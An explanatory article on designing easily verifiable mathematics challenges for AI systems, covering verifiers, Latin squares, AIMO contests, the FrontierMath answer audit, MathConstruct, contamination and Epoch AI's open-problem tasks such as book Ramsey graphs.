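# Designing easily verifiable challenges to measure and direct AI progress in mathematics

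## What makes a mathematical answer easy to check

Some mathematical problems are very hard to solve, yet a short computer program can check their answers. For example, a problem may ask for a graph, matrix or polynomial with certain properties. Even if nobody knows how to find one, an ordinary laptop can check a proposed example in seconds. Researchers use such problems to measure whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do new mathematics, and to steer those systems towards results that mathematicians want. The program that accepts or rejects proposed solutions to a particular problem is called a verifier.

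Mathematicians publish their results as prose arguments, often long ones, which other specialists check by reading. A verifier is appealing because it replaces this reading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the reading as laborious and error-prone even for humans when it launched the open-problems part of *FrontierMath*, its family of mathematics tests, in early 2026. It also did not trust AI systems to check advanced material this way.

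On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by one of its models, with results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with a complete proof that a computer can check. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which the paper describes as normal for research at this level. The remaining manuscripts need human readers, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

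Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, avoid having to read through solutions by choosing problems with a wide generator-verifier gap, meaning that solutions are much harder to find than to check. One problem in their HorizonMath collection is among the clearest examples of this gap.

### Three Latin squares of order 10

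A Latin square of order n is an n-by-n grid filled with n symbols so that each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and every column. (A finished sudoku is a Latin square of order 9 that obeys one further rule.) Two Latin squares of the same order are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every possible ordered pair of symbols exactly once. Here are two squares of order 4, from Rubin, Bright and colleagues, with the overlay on the right:

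```
0 1 2 3     0 1 2 3     00 11 22 33
1 0 3 2     2 3 0 1     12 03 30 21
2 3 0 1     3 2 1 0     23 32 01 10
3 2 1 0     1 0 3 2     31 20 13 02
```

All sixteen pairs from 00 to 33 appear, so the squares are orthogonal. A third square of order 4 is orthogonal to both, so the three are mutually orthogonal.

The Korean mathematician Choi Seok-jeong reported in 1700 that he could not find a pair of orthogonal Latin squares of order 10. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1782 that no pair exists for order 10 or any other order that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. He was right about orders 2 and 6, but E. T. Parker constructed a pair of order 10 in 1959. Mathematicians have been looking for a triple ever since (Bright, Keita and Stevens, 2025, *Myrvold's Results on Orthogonal Triples of 10 × 10 Latin Squares*).

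A person could check a proposed set of three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10 by hand. The verifier first confirms that every entry in the three 10-by-10 tables is a digit from 0 to 9, then checks that no digit repeats within any of the 60 rows and columns. Finally, the verifier overlays the tables two at a time, which gives three overlays of 100 ordered pairs each, and checks all 300 pairs for repeats within an overlay. Only 100 different pairs exist, so an overlay without repeats must contain every one of them.

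Finding such a triple is much harder. There are about 10³⁷ Latin squares of order 10, hence about 10¹¹¹ ordered triples. Many of these are equivalent, since renaming the digits within one square, or reordering the rows or columns of all three squares together, never affects orthogonality. Counting equivalent triples only once cuts the total by a factor of at most 10!⁵, roughly 6 × 10³², leaving more than 10⁷⁸. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need over 10⁵² years. Real search programs are much more efficient and abandon a half-filled square as soon as it breaks a rule, but the space is still too large for them to search completely, according to *Improved Lower Bounds for Mutually Orthogonal Latin Squares (MOLS) at 33 Orders* (Rosin, 2026). As of November 2026 the problem was open, and mathematicians knew only that the largest mutually orthogonal set of order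 10 has between two and six members.

Checking a triple gives a completely reliable yes or no, but the number of conditions it satisfies is a much weaker guide to where a solution might be. *Enumeration of MOLS of small order* (Egan and Wanless, 2014) contains the best failed attempt, in which one square is orthogonal to two others, and those two produce 91 of the 100 pairs when overlaid. The three squares therefore produce 291 of the 300 pairs required. Yet all three have a symmetry that, according to an earlier exhaustive search, no square in an orthogonal triple can have. A solver that tried to repair the last nine pairs while keeping even one of the squares intact would be certain to fail.

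### Certificates, and why the gap is not a theorem

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact notion that resembles the generator-verifier gap. A class of yes-or-no questions belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, if the question is whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, a valid colouring is the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can always find the answer quickly when it can check a certificate quickly.

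Three orthogonal squares resemble a certificate in this sense, and the comparison helps intuition, but it doesn't show that they are hard to find. Complexity theory deals with infinite families of questions of growing size, whereas order 10 is a single question. Some very short program answers it instantly, by printing either three correct squares or the word "none", but nobody knows which program. Rosin raised a related point in a prompt to an AI model. Search time for the hardest NP problems is usually expected to grow exponentially with the length of the input, but here the input is only the order and the number of squares wanted. That is a few bits, and an exponential of a few bits is not large. No known theorem makes the triple hard to find. The evidence for its difficulty is that able people and large computers have failed with the methods tried so far, and one good idea could change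 that.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found larger sets of mutually orthogonal Latin squares than anyone had known for 33 other orders between 22 and 494, and Rosin published them in November 2026. The first success, six squares of order 74, came from a prompt that gave the model up to twelve hours on a 16-core machine. Rosin wrote the checking code himself instead of relying on the model's. For the four new squares of order 22, the code checks 176 rows and columns and 2,904 ordered pairs, and anyone who runs it can accept the squares without following the algebra behind them. The same paper concludes that four mutually orthogonal squares exist for every order above 10. The program alone can't verify that conclusion, which also depends on published results about all the other orders.

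### What a rejection leaves open

When a verifier rejects a triple, it rules out only that triple. A program can confirm that a proposed object works, but no number of rejections can confirm that no such object exists. Wang and colleagues place the order-10 triple in the easiest of their three tiers of unsolved problems, which they judge likely to be solved with known techniques or near-term AI. None of the nine models they tested produced one. Their failure could mean that the models were too weak or that no such triple exists.

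Epoch AI gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A counterexample of moderate size would be easy to verify, but mathematicians believe the conjecture, so an AI system's failure to find one would carry no information. Epoch AI therefore leaves such questions out.

Proving that something does not exist can take enormous effort, as another question about order 10 shows. A projective plane of order 10 is a finite geometry with 111 points and 111 lines, in which any two points share exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. Such a plane exists if and only if nine mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10 exist. In 1989 Lam, Thiel and Swiercz finished a huge computer search and found no plane, and a second search in 2011 found none either. Both searches depended on intricate custom code and produced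 no certificate that an outsider could check. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, therefore redid the work with SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true and write out a proof when it cannot. They also found no plane, but their count of the intermediate cases differed from the counts in both earlier searches, which had also differed from each other.

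*Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) reports that the proofs for just one part of that problem took up about a terabyte. By contrast, three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order ten, if they exist, can be written in 300 digits. The definition of NP has a similar asymmetry, since it guarantees a short certificate for every "yes" answer but not for a "no".

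### Three ways for a machine to check

The oldest automatic check compares the submission with a stored answer. GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems from 2021, uses this check. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, quotes a question about the combined capacity of two schools, to which the answer is 150. The grading program only has to recognise that number. However, somebody must know the answer beforehand, and there must be only one answer, or at least one agreed way of writing it. The order-10 triple meets neither condition. No such triple is known, and if one were stored, renaming its digits and reordering its rows and columns would produce a vast number of other correct triples. The comparison would fail these even though they solve the problem, an error called a false rejection.

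A program that tests properties, like the one for Latin squares, avoids this. It accepts any correct triple, including one that its programmer never imagined, and nobody needs to have solved the problem first. It does require an object to inspect and a complete list of conditions. If a condition is missing, the result can be a false acceptance, in which the verifier passes an answer that does not achieve what the problem's author intended. For example, a verifier might test the 300 pairs but not the 60 rows and columns. Someone could then submit one table whose first row is all 0s, second row all 1s and so on, a second table built the same way by columns, and any ordinary Latin square as the third. Every overlay contains all 100 pairs, so the verifier would accept the tables as a solution to a famous problem, even though the first two are not Latin squares.

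The third method is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most work in this field uses Lean. A proof assistant does not need an object to check, so it can handle statements about all numbers or about the absence of a structure, and it can remove the one-sidedness. For instance, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives an AI system 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and awards credit for proving or disproving any of them in Lean. This method requires extra work from whoever prepares the problem, who has to translate it into the formal language without changing its meaning, and from the solver, who has to spell out every step.

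### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to different AI systems under the same conditions, reporting failures as well as successes. A company's announcement of a solved problem, by contrast, may not disclose how many other problems the system tried or at what cost. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that controlled testing addresses most doubts about such announcements, but not the concern about contamination.

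Contamination means that a problem's solution is in a model's training data, or in something the model can look up during the test. The model may then reproduce the answer instead of working it out, and a verifier cannot detect this, since a copied triple of squares passes the same checks as a discovered one. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, the full solution is in the literature and the model repeats it. Towards the other end, the model combines known results and techniques in a new way, as much legitimate research does. It can be hard to judge where a particular solution falls.

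Unsolved problems protect a test from memorized answers, because a solution that nobody has found cannot be in the training data. This is Wang and colleagues' main argument for building a test from them. Property checks also help, because publishing the conditions for a Latin square doesn't reveal how to meet them, while publishing a stored answer ruins the question. The protection lasts only until someone solves the problem. Finding four mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 22 was a sound test of discovery until Rosin put them in a text file in a public repository, where a model that can search the web can now find them. Epoch AI therefore removes a problem from its open set as soon as a person or a machine has solved it.

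## Setting problems whose answers are already known

Most mathematics tests for AI systems still use problems that somebody has already solved. A known answer guarantees that a solution exists, so a model that fails has missed something a person could find. There is no such guarantee for an open problem such as finding three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10. The hard part for the designer is writing a question whose answer a machine can check against the known one, but which a solver is unlikely to answer correctly without doing the mathematics.

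### Integer answers in competitions

The simplest answer format is a whole number in a fixed range. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets founded, uses this format in contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Contestants submit a program that must give one answer to each of 50 unseen problems. For the first contest, in 2024, the main award required at least 47 correct answers. Prizewinners also had to publish their code, data and model parameters, a condition that excludes the closed models of the big AI companies.

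In that first contest, programs reported each answer modulo 1000 (the remainder after division by 1000), according to *Data Understanding*, a contestant's working notes. The third contest widened the range to 0–99,999, as *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) explains. Random guessing is ineffective in both, since it would average one correct answer in 20 contests with 1,000 possible answers and one in 2,000 contests with 100,000.

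However, a wide range of allowed answers can contain few plausible ones. One practice problem for the third contest uses a complicated double sum to define a number N with almost 69,000 digits. It lets 2^k be the largest power of 2 that divides N, and asks for the remainder when 2^k is divided by 5⁷, or 78,125. Taking the remainder only fits the answer into the contest's range, and all the mathematics is in finding k. Here k is 20, so 2^k is 1,048,576 and the answer is 32,951. A solver who only suspects that k is below 50 has a one in 50 chance of getting the answer by guessing k.

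Trying small cases further improves the odds of guessing the answer. The problem builds N from n = (2·3·5·7·11·13)¹⁵. For n = 6, 30 and 210, a quick laptop computation with the same formula gives k = 1, 2 and 3, one for each odd prime factor. The values n = 3, 3³ and 3⁷ also give 1, 2 and 3, which suggests 4 for 3¹⁵. Since the original n has five odd prime factors, the solver can guess 5 × 4 = 20 and get full marks without proving anything, or even noticing that N is the sum of the 1024th powers of the divisors of n.

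So a designer should count the answers that a well-informed guesser would still consider, and should run the small cases before publishing. Rute (2024), in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, quotes the organisers' promise that the second contest would require reasoning instead of brute force or guesswork. Looking for patterns in small cases does not always work, though. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, told an open model to start every problem of the third contest from small cases, and the model scored 37, compared with an average of 39.3 with the ordinary prompt.

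Asking several questions about one problem also lowers the odds of a lucky guess, but by less than it seems. Schmitt's *IMProofBench*, a proposal for a proof-based benchmark, adds short sub-questions that a script can grade. One set asks whether a claim holds for all finite groups, for the abelian ones and for the cyclic ones. Every cyclic group is abelian, so a "yes" for a larger class forces a "yes" for the smaller ones, and only four of the eight possible combinations of answers are consistent. Another example asks for a count at the parameter values 3, 8 and 1000. Direct enumeration is infeasible at 1000, so the solver has to find a general formula, though not prove it.

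### One answer per problem

A solver can run the verifier on its own attempts at the Latin-square problem, but in an integer-answer contest only the organiser has the answer key. The solver may have the right number among its candidates and not be able to tell which one it is, which is why Nakago calls these problems easy to guess and hard to verify.

Nitarach's program made up to eight attempts at each problem and submitted an answer that came up often, giving extra weight to confident attempts. It averaged 39.3 correct answers. When the organisers analysed the same model, they found the right answer among 20 attempts on about 45.5 problems, and among 100 attempts on about 49. Letting contestants submit 20 answers per problem would therefore add about six points without any improvement in the mathematics. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts is called pass@k,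 and it is not comparable with a score from single submissions.

The ranking also depended on luck. Over 21 runs, Nitarach's unchanged program scored from 34 to 42. The problems arrived one at a time in random order, so a program had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what would follow. Nakago estimates that if 200 contestants used an erratic strategy with a lower average score, about four would reach 45, which a steadier program with a higher average would almost never do. Nakago suggests that future organisers show all the problems at the start.

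The winner of the first contest solved 29 of the 50 problems. *Math Test?* recounts how a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the second with 34. In the third, which ended in spring 2026, the top score was about 46, and nobody reached the 47 needed for the main award. These results show what open models could do with limited time and hardware, which in the third contest meant five hours on a single H100 processor. Commercial models with enough computing power had already solved all 50 problems of the second contest in 2025, according to Nitarach. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize launched a contest with six olympiad-style problems in which experts grade complete proofs (AIMO Prize, 2026).

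### FrontierMath and the audit of its answers

FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 applies the known-answer format to much harder mathematics. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. The model submits a short Python program that must return the answer within 30 seconds. The answer is often an integer, but it can also be a symbolic expression or another object, which makes it easier to write problems whose answers are hard to guess. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that someone who skips most of the work should have at most a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Even if the chance were 1% on every problem, a guesser would average only three or four correct answers on the whole benchmark.

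Schmitt objects that short answers can still be reached by shortcuts and educated guesses, and that they favour some areas of mathematics over others, since problems in set theory and logic rarely have a numerical answer. The answers themselves turned out to be a larger problem for FrontierMath.

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review followed, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the original set. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers of corrections and removals:

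| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems. Schmitt put the usual error rate in benchmark answers at 5–10%, so FrontierMath's was at least four times as high. One likely reason is that few people can check a research-level answer, and checking one can take days, which limits how many they can check.

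When the stored answer is wrong, the grading program rejects every model that solves the problem correctly. If all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had wrong answers on file, a perfect solver would have scored 62%. The real limit was probably higher, because some corrections may not have changed the answer. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* drew its conclusion partly from 32 runs of GPT-5. Some of the problems that looked out of reach may have had wrong answers on file. The grading program can also accept a wrong answer if a model makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

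The corrections raised scores for all models and left the rankings broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch AI that Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces. This is to be expected, since every model capable of solving a problem loses the same point when the answer on file is wrong. A weak model loses nothing because it would have failed the problem anyway. Such errors therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak models even when they preserve the order. A flawed benchmark can still rank models fairly well even if it poorly measures how much mathematics the best one can do.

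Scores from before and after the audit are not comparable. On the old version, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0% and Claude Opus 5 73.2%. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and normally tests on the other 41, and 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of those. The rise since GPT-5.4 Pro reflects both better models and a corrected answer key, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

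A designer can reduce the risk of storing a wrong answer by having a second person derive each answer without seeing the first. Somebody should also redo a problem if several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the stored one. Using models this way makes the test partly dependent on the systems it is meant to measure, so a human still has to settle each disagreement by checking the mathematics.

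### MathConstruct: many valid answers and many versions

A problem with a known solution can have other correct answers, so comparing responses with a stored answer works only when that answer is unique. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) turns competition problems into construction problems, which ask for a concrete mathematical object with stated properties, and includes a verifier for each. One problem asks for a 10-by-10 matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and rank at most 3, which means that every row is a combination of the same three lists of numbers.

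One solution puts (i − j)² in row i and column j. The diagonal is zero and every other entry is positive. Expanding the square gives i² − 2ij + j², so each row is a combination of the lists (1, 1, 1, …), (1, 2, 3, …) and (1, 4, 9, …). Many other matrices work, and the verifier accepts any with the right size, signs and rank. The same formula works for any size, so the benchmark can generate new versions automatically by changing 10 to another number between 6 and 15.

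Asking for the object also stops solvers from getting some answers by spotting a pattern. Another problem in the set involves filling an n-by-n board with the numbers 1 to n². An uphill path starts at a cell smaller than all its neighbours and moves through adjacent cells to ever larger numbers. The original olympiad question asks for the smallest possible number of such paths. For boards of side 1, 2 and 3, the minimum is 1, 5 and 13, and a program can confirm the 13 by trying all 362,880 fillings. The differences are 4 and 8, so the next is presumably 12, which gives 25 for side 4 and suggests the correct formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. Omni-MATH, an earlier benchmark, accepts that formula as the full answer. MathConstruct gives the solver the number 25 and asks for a filling that achieves it. A 4-by-4 board has about 21 trillion fillings, so trying them all is far harder than for side 3.

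A drawback is that the question now reveals the optimum, and the solver no longer has to show that nothing smaller is possible. The format also suits only some mathematics. Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 competition problems, picked 158 and kept 121. Of these, 54 are in number theory and only four are in geometry.

To see how far brute force could go, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions. It scored 5% without running code, 10% when told to write a brute-force search, and 18% when told to solve small cases by brute force and generalise. The team kept the problems this last method solved because it considered finding a pattern and extending it to be real mathematical reasoning. That is a fair view if the test is meant to measure discovery, but less so if a reader takes the score as a sign that the model could justify its answers.

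Testing variations of each problem gives a stricter measure. The 121 problems have 455 versions, nearly four each, and a model's robust accuracy counts a problem only if the model solves every version. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each of four versions would solve all four one time in 16. Claude's score fell from 18% to 6% by this measure. The designer has to choose the sizes carefully, however. When n = 2, any matrix with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers elsewhere satisfies the rank condition. Very large versions mostly test whether a model can write out thousands of characters without a mistake.

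The results changed as the team revised the benchmark. In February 2025, Balunović and colleagues reported a top score of 54% on the first version, which had 126 problems. The abstract for a July conference lists 127 problems and a top score of 41%. In the current version, OpenAI's o3-mini has an average accuracy of 60.5% and a robust accuracy of 41.3%, so the 41% in the abstract was probably robust accuracy, the stricter measure. By the end of September 2025, GPT-5 averaged 82.0%, and the team had dropped five problems and corrected the verifiers of five others. Checking properties removes the need for a stored answer, but the checking code can contain mistakes.

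### Memorized answers

Memorization inflates a score in proportion to what the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark and has also memorized the answers to a random tenth of it. The model will score 46%, because the memorized answers help on a tenth of the remaining 60%.

New versions of a problem protect against this only partly. Asking for a 10-by-10 matrix instead of a 7-by-7 one defeats a model that memorized the matrix, but not one that memorized a formula such as (i − j)², which works for every size. Balunović and colleagues looked for contamination by having a model reword all the problems and then retesting 12 models. Only o1-mini did noticeably worse on the reworded set, by about 4 percentage points, and that difference was not significant after correcting for the 12 tests. Rewording would detect a model that had memorized a question's text,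 but might miss one that had learned the method from a published solution.

FrontierMath relies on secrecy instead, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which describes the old version of the benchmark, says that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI held back the rest, so it could compare the two groups. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the held-back ones, which might suggest memorization. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Tier 4 had only 20 held-back problems, so each one moved the score on that group by five points, and the comparison could reveal only a large effect.

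Even if a problem is kept secret, published results can help a model solve it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web during the test, since the problems are not public and the rules allow looking up mathematics papers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A designer can search for such shortcuts before accepting a problem, and can now use a model to do it.

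### Human knowledge as the ceiling

This format can only use problems that someone has already solved, which limits how hard they can be. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the traditional approach as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do within hours, and calls it obsolete. Once a model solves 40 of 41 problems, a better model can solve only one more, even though plenty of harder mathematics remains. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, scored 3% on the 68 unsolved Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom selected. The Erdős problems also differ from Tier 4 in requiring a complete proof in Lean, but the gap still shows that a nearly perfect score on problems with known answers implies little about performance on open ones.

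Epoch AI responded by adding *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, whose problems don't need known solutions. A stored answer can even lead a grader to mark a better one wrong. If a 2025 benchmark had asked for the size of the largest set of mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 22 that anyone could construct, the stored answer would have been at most three, and the grading program would have rejected the set of four that GPT-6 Astra found in 2026.

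## Turning an unsolved question into a checkable task

Most open questions in mathematics ask for a proof rather than an object that a verifier can test. To make such a question automatically checkable, someone has to specify a kind of finite object or computer program that would settle it, or at least amount to real progress. Epoch AI published 14 questions in this form in January 2026 as a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, and had expanded the collection to 50 by 31 July.

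Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the collection's editorial board, writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that converting an unsolved question into a checkable task involves "pretty interesting mathematics". The resulting task often covers only one side of the original question, because a verifier cannot confirm that an object does not exist.

### One object, a record or a formula

In the simplest tasks, the solver has to produce a single object. A Hadamard matrix of order 668, for example, is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly 334 places. A verifier only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows. No one had found such a matrix when Epoch AI added the problem in February 2026, and a team that included Anthropic's model Claude reported one in August.

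An object is most valuable to mathematicians when finding it seems to require a new idea. Another task in the pilot was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with integer coefficients whose roots have the symmetry group M23. A computer can check a given polynomial quickly, but large, highly optimised searches had failed to find one that worked. Epoch AI chose the problem because solving it seemed to require a conceptual approach. Researchers working with AI found a solution in August 2026.

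In a record problem, the goal is to find an object better than the best published one on a stated measure. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* is about elliptic curves, which are defined by equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Solutions in which x and y are both fractions can be combined by a fixed rule to produce more solutions. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to produce all of them, apart from a finite number of exceptions. In 2024 Elkies and Klagsbrun raised the record rank to 29, the first improvement in eighteen years. The task was to find a curve of rank at least 30.

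The solver submits the five coefficients that define a curve and the x-coordinates of 30 points. The verifier computes a matching y for each, rejects the submission if any y is not rational, and checks that the points are independent. The task is checkable because it asks only for a rank of at least 30, which 30 independent points prove. Proving that the rank is exactly 30 is much harder. For the curve of rank at least 30 that Claude and two researchers found in August 2026, determining the exact rank still depends on unproved conjectures.

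Even the smallest improvement on the record passes such a test, so how much a pass means depends on how hard people had already tried. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore only includes record problems where mathematicians have put significant effort into the current record. It counts a problem as solved once somebody beats that record, because the new record will have had less attention. Litt thinks that only hindsight can show whether a record came from a new idea or from more computing.

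Some questions ask for a closed form, a finite formula built from an agreed list of standard functions and constants. A verifier can test a proposed formula by evaluating it and comparing the result with the number's value, computed to many digits by brute force. This works even when the number has no known formula. Leonhard Euler, for example, computed the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … as 1.644934 a few years before he discovered that it equals π²/6.

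Matching digits are evidence for a formula but do not prove it. The number e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number, so a test to 12 decimal places would accept the false claim that it is whole. Comparing more digits makes such coincidences less likely. The designer must also specify which functions are allowed, since otherwise a solver could define a new symbol as the sum and submit that.

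### The book-graph problem

Many questions cover infinitely many cases, so no single object can settle them. One such question from the pilot concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with some pairs joined by edges. The book graph B_n consists of n triangles that share one edge, like pages attached to a spine. The complement of a graph has the same vertices and joins exactly the pairs that the original does not.

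The Ramsey number R(B_(n−1), B_n) is the smallest N such that every graph on N vertices either contains B_(n−1) or has a complement that contains B_n. In 1978 Rousseau and Sheehan proved that it is at most 4n − 1. Epoch AI's *Ramsey numbers for book graphs*, the contributor's account of the problem, poses the problem of proving that it equals 4n − 1 for every n. Since the upper bound is known, the remaining task is to construct, for each n, a graph on 4n − 2 vertices that does not contain B_(n−1) and whose complement does not contain B_n.

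The notation can mislead a solver. The summary in Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* describes B_n as a book graph "on n vertices", but the prompt for AI systems gives it n + 2 vertices and n triangles. The prompt matches the definition in the literature, including *Lower Bounds for Book Ramsey Numbers* (Wesley, 2024) and *Book Ramsey numbers via algebraic constructions* (Dai and Lin, 2026). A book on n vertices has only n − 2 triangles, so under the summary's definition, the 1978 theorem would rule out any suitable graph with more than 4n − 10 vertices, and the task would be impossible for every n.

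The case n = 2 is small enough to check by hand. It requires a graph on six vertices that has no triangle and whose complement has no B_2, which is two triangles sharing an edge. The graph K_3,3 meets both conditions. It has three vertices on each side and joins every vertex on the left to every vertex on the right. The two ends of each of its 9 edges lie on opposite sides and have no common neighbour, so the graph has no triangle. The complement has 6 edges, each joining two vertices on the same side. Those two vertices have only one common neighbour in the complement, the third vertex on that side, so each edge lies in exactly one triangle and the complement contains no B_2.

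K_3,3 still works if we remove one, two or three edges that have no vertex in common. K_3,3 and the three graphs made this way are the only solutions for n = 2, since Wesley counted exactly four by computer.

The same check works for any n. For every joined pair of vertices, the verifier counts the common neighbours and confirms that there are at most n − 2. For every unjoined pair, it counts the vertices joined to neither and confirms that there are at most n − 1. When n = 100, the graph has 398 vertices and 79,003 pairs, and each pair has 396 other vertices to inspect, so the check takes about 31 million simple steps. Searching for the forbidden books one at a time would mean examining more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible positions.

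### Why large cases defeat search

For n = 2, the graph has six labelled vertices and 32,768 possible sets of edges, so a laptop can try them all. For n = 22, it has 86 vertices and about 10¹¹⁰⁰ possible sets.

Searchers therefore look for graphs with a lot of symmetry. They arrange the vertices in two rings of 2n − 1, and whether two vertices are joined depends only on which rings they are in and how many steps apart they are. Wesley found graphs this way, as did Lidický, McKinley and colleagues (2024) in *Small Ramsey numbers for books, wheels, and generalizations*. In their graphs, two vertices in the second ring are joined exactly when the corresponding vertices in the first are not. This extra rule leaves only 3n − 2 yes-or-no choices, which give about 270 million possible graphs for n = 10, 2 × 10¹⁹ for n = 22, and 5 × 10⁸⁹ for n = 100.

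Lidický and colleagues found graphs for every n up to 21, but had to start a new search for each n, and the searches became slow at 22. They saw no pattern in their many solutions. For n = 13 alone, they found 581 different graphs with the two-ring symmetry, most of which had no other symmetry that might have hinted at a general rule.

Listing every solution, symmetric or not, is even harder. Wesley's program took about 15 minutes to do this for n = 5 and more than 11 days for n = 6.

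Wesley also found a rule that covers infinitely many values of n without a search. It works when 2n − 1 is a prime or a power of a prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For n = 3, each ring has five vertices, numbered 0 to 4, and the arithmetic is modulo 5, where the nonzero squares are 1 and 4. The rule joins two vertices in the first ring, or in different rings, if their difference is a nonzero square. It joins two vertices in the second ring if their difference is not a square. In the resulting graph on ten vertices, any two joined vertices have at most one common neighbour, and for any two unjoined vertices, at most two others are joined to neither, as the problem requires.

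The rule fails at n = 22 because 43 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Modulo 43, the difference between vertices 0 and 1 is 1 in one direction, which is a square, and 42 in the other, which is not. The rule would therefore both join and not join them. At n = 23 the ring would have 45 vertices, which is not a power of a prime, so the rule does not apply. The rule covers only 20 of the 79 values from 22 to 100.

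### Testing an algorithm on unsolved cases

Epoch AI turned the general question into a programming task. The solver writes a Python function that takes n and returns the graph as a string of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each pair of vertices in a fixed order. For any n up to 100, the function must finish within a minute on a typical laptop. Epoch AI tests such algorithms on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for search to be practical.

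Each correct graph proves that the Ramsey number is 4n − 1 for that n. If a program keeps finding such graphs within a minute each, despite the vast number of candidates, it has probably captured a general rule. This is strong evidence that the formula holds for all n, but not a proof, because the program might fail for an untested n. Mathematicians would still have to extract the rule from the code and prove that it always works.

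A closely related problem shows that an exception can be easy to miss. Dai and Lin proved that R(B_(n−2), B_n) is at most 4n − 3 for every n ≥ 3 except n = 6, where the formula gives 21 but the true value is 22. Testing every n from 7 to 1,000 would have revealed no exception.

A program could also pass without containing a general rule. If graphs with the two-ring symmetry exist for every n up to 100, a list of them would fit into less than two kilobytes, because each takes 3n − 2 bits. Somebody could find them with months of computing and paste the list into the function, which the prompt doesn't forbid. Testing some values of n far above 100 would be a good defence, though the designer would have to allow more time for each.

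The number of unsolved cases also shrank during 2026. Epoch AI reports that David Turturean, using several AI models, found two more infinite families, based on constructions in the literature, and produced a search program that handled all remaining values up to 56. Others later found a graph for n = 70 and further families. Solving the cases from 22 to 56, which nobody had fully covered in January, is therefore no longer evidence that a solver has discovered something. The general problem was still unsolved on 22 September, when Epoch AI stopped posting partial results.

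### Adapting the question to the test

Some questions are only about what happens when n is large enough. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* is about a sequence H(n). (Hypergraphs are like graphs, except that an edge can contain any number of vertices.) Mathematicians knew a lower bound k_n for H(n) and believed that the bound could be improved by a constant factor for all sufficiently large n. Such a claim implies nothing about any particular n, so no finite test could contradict it.

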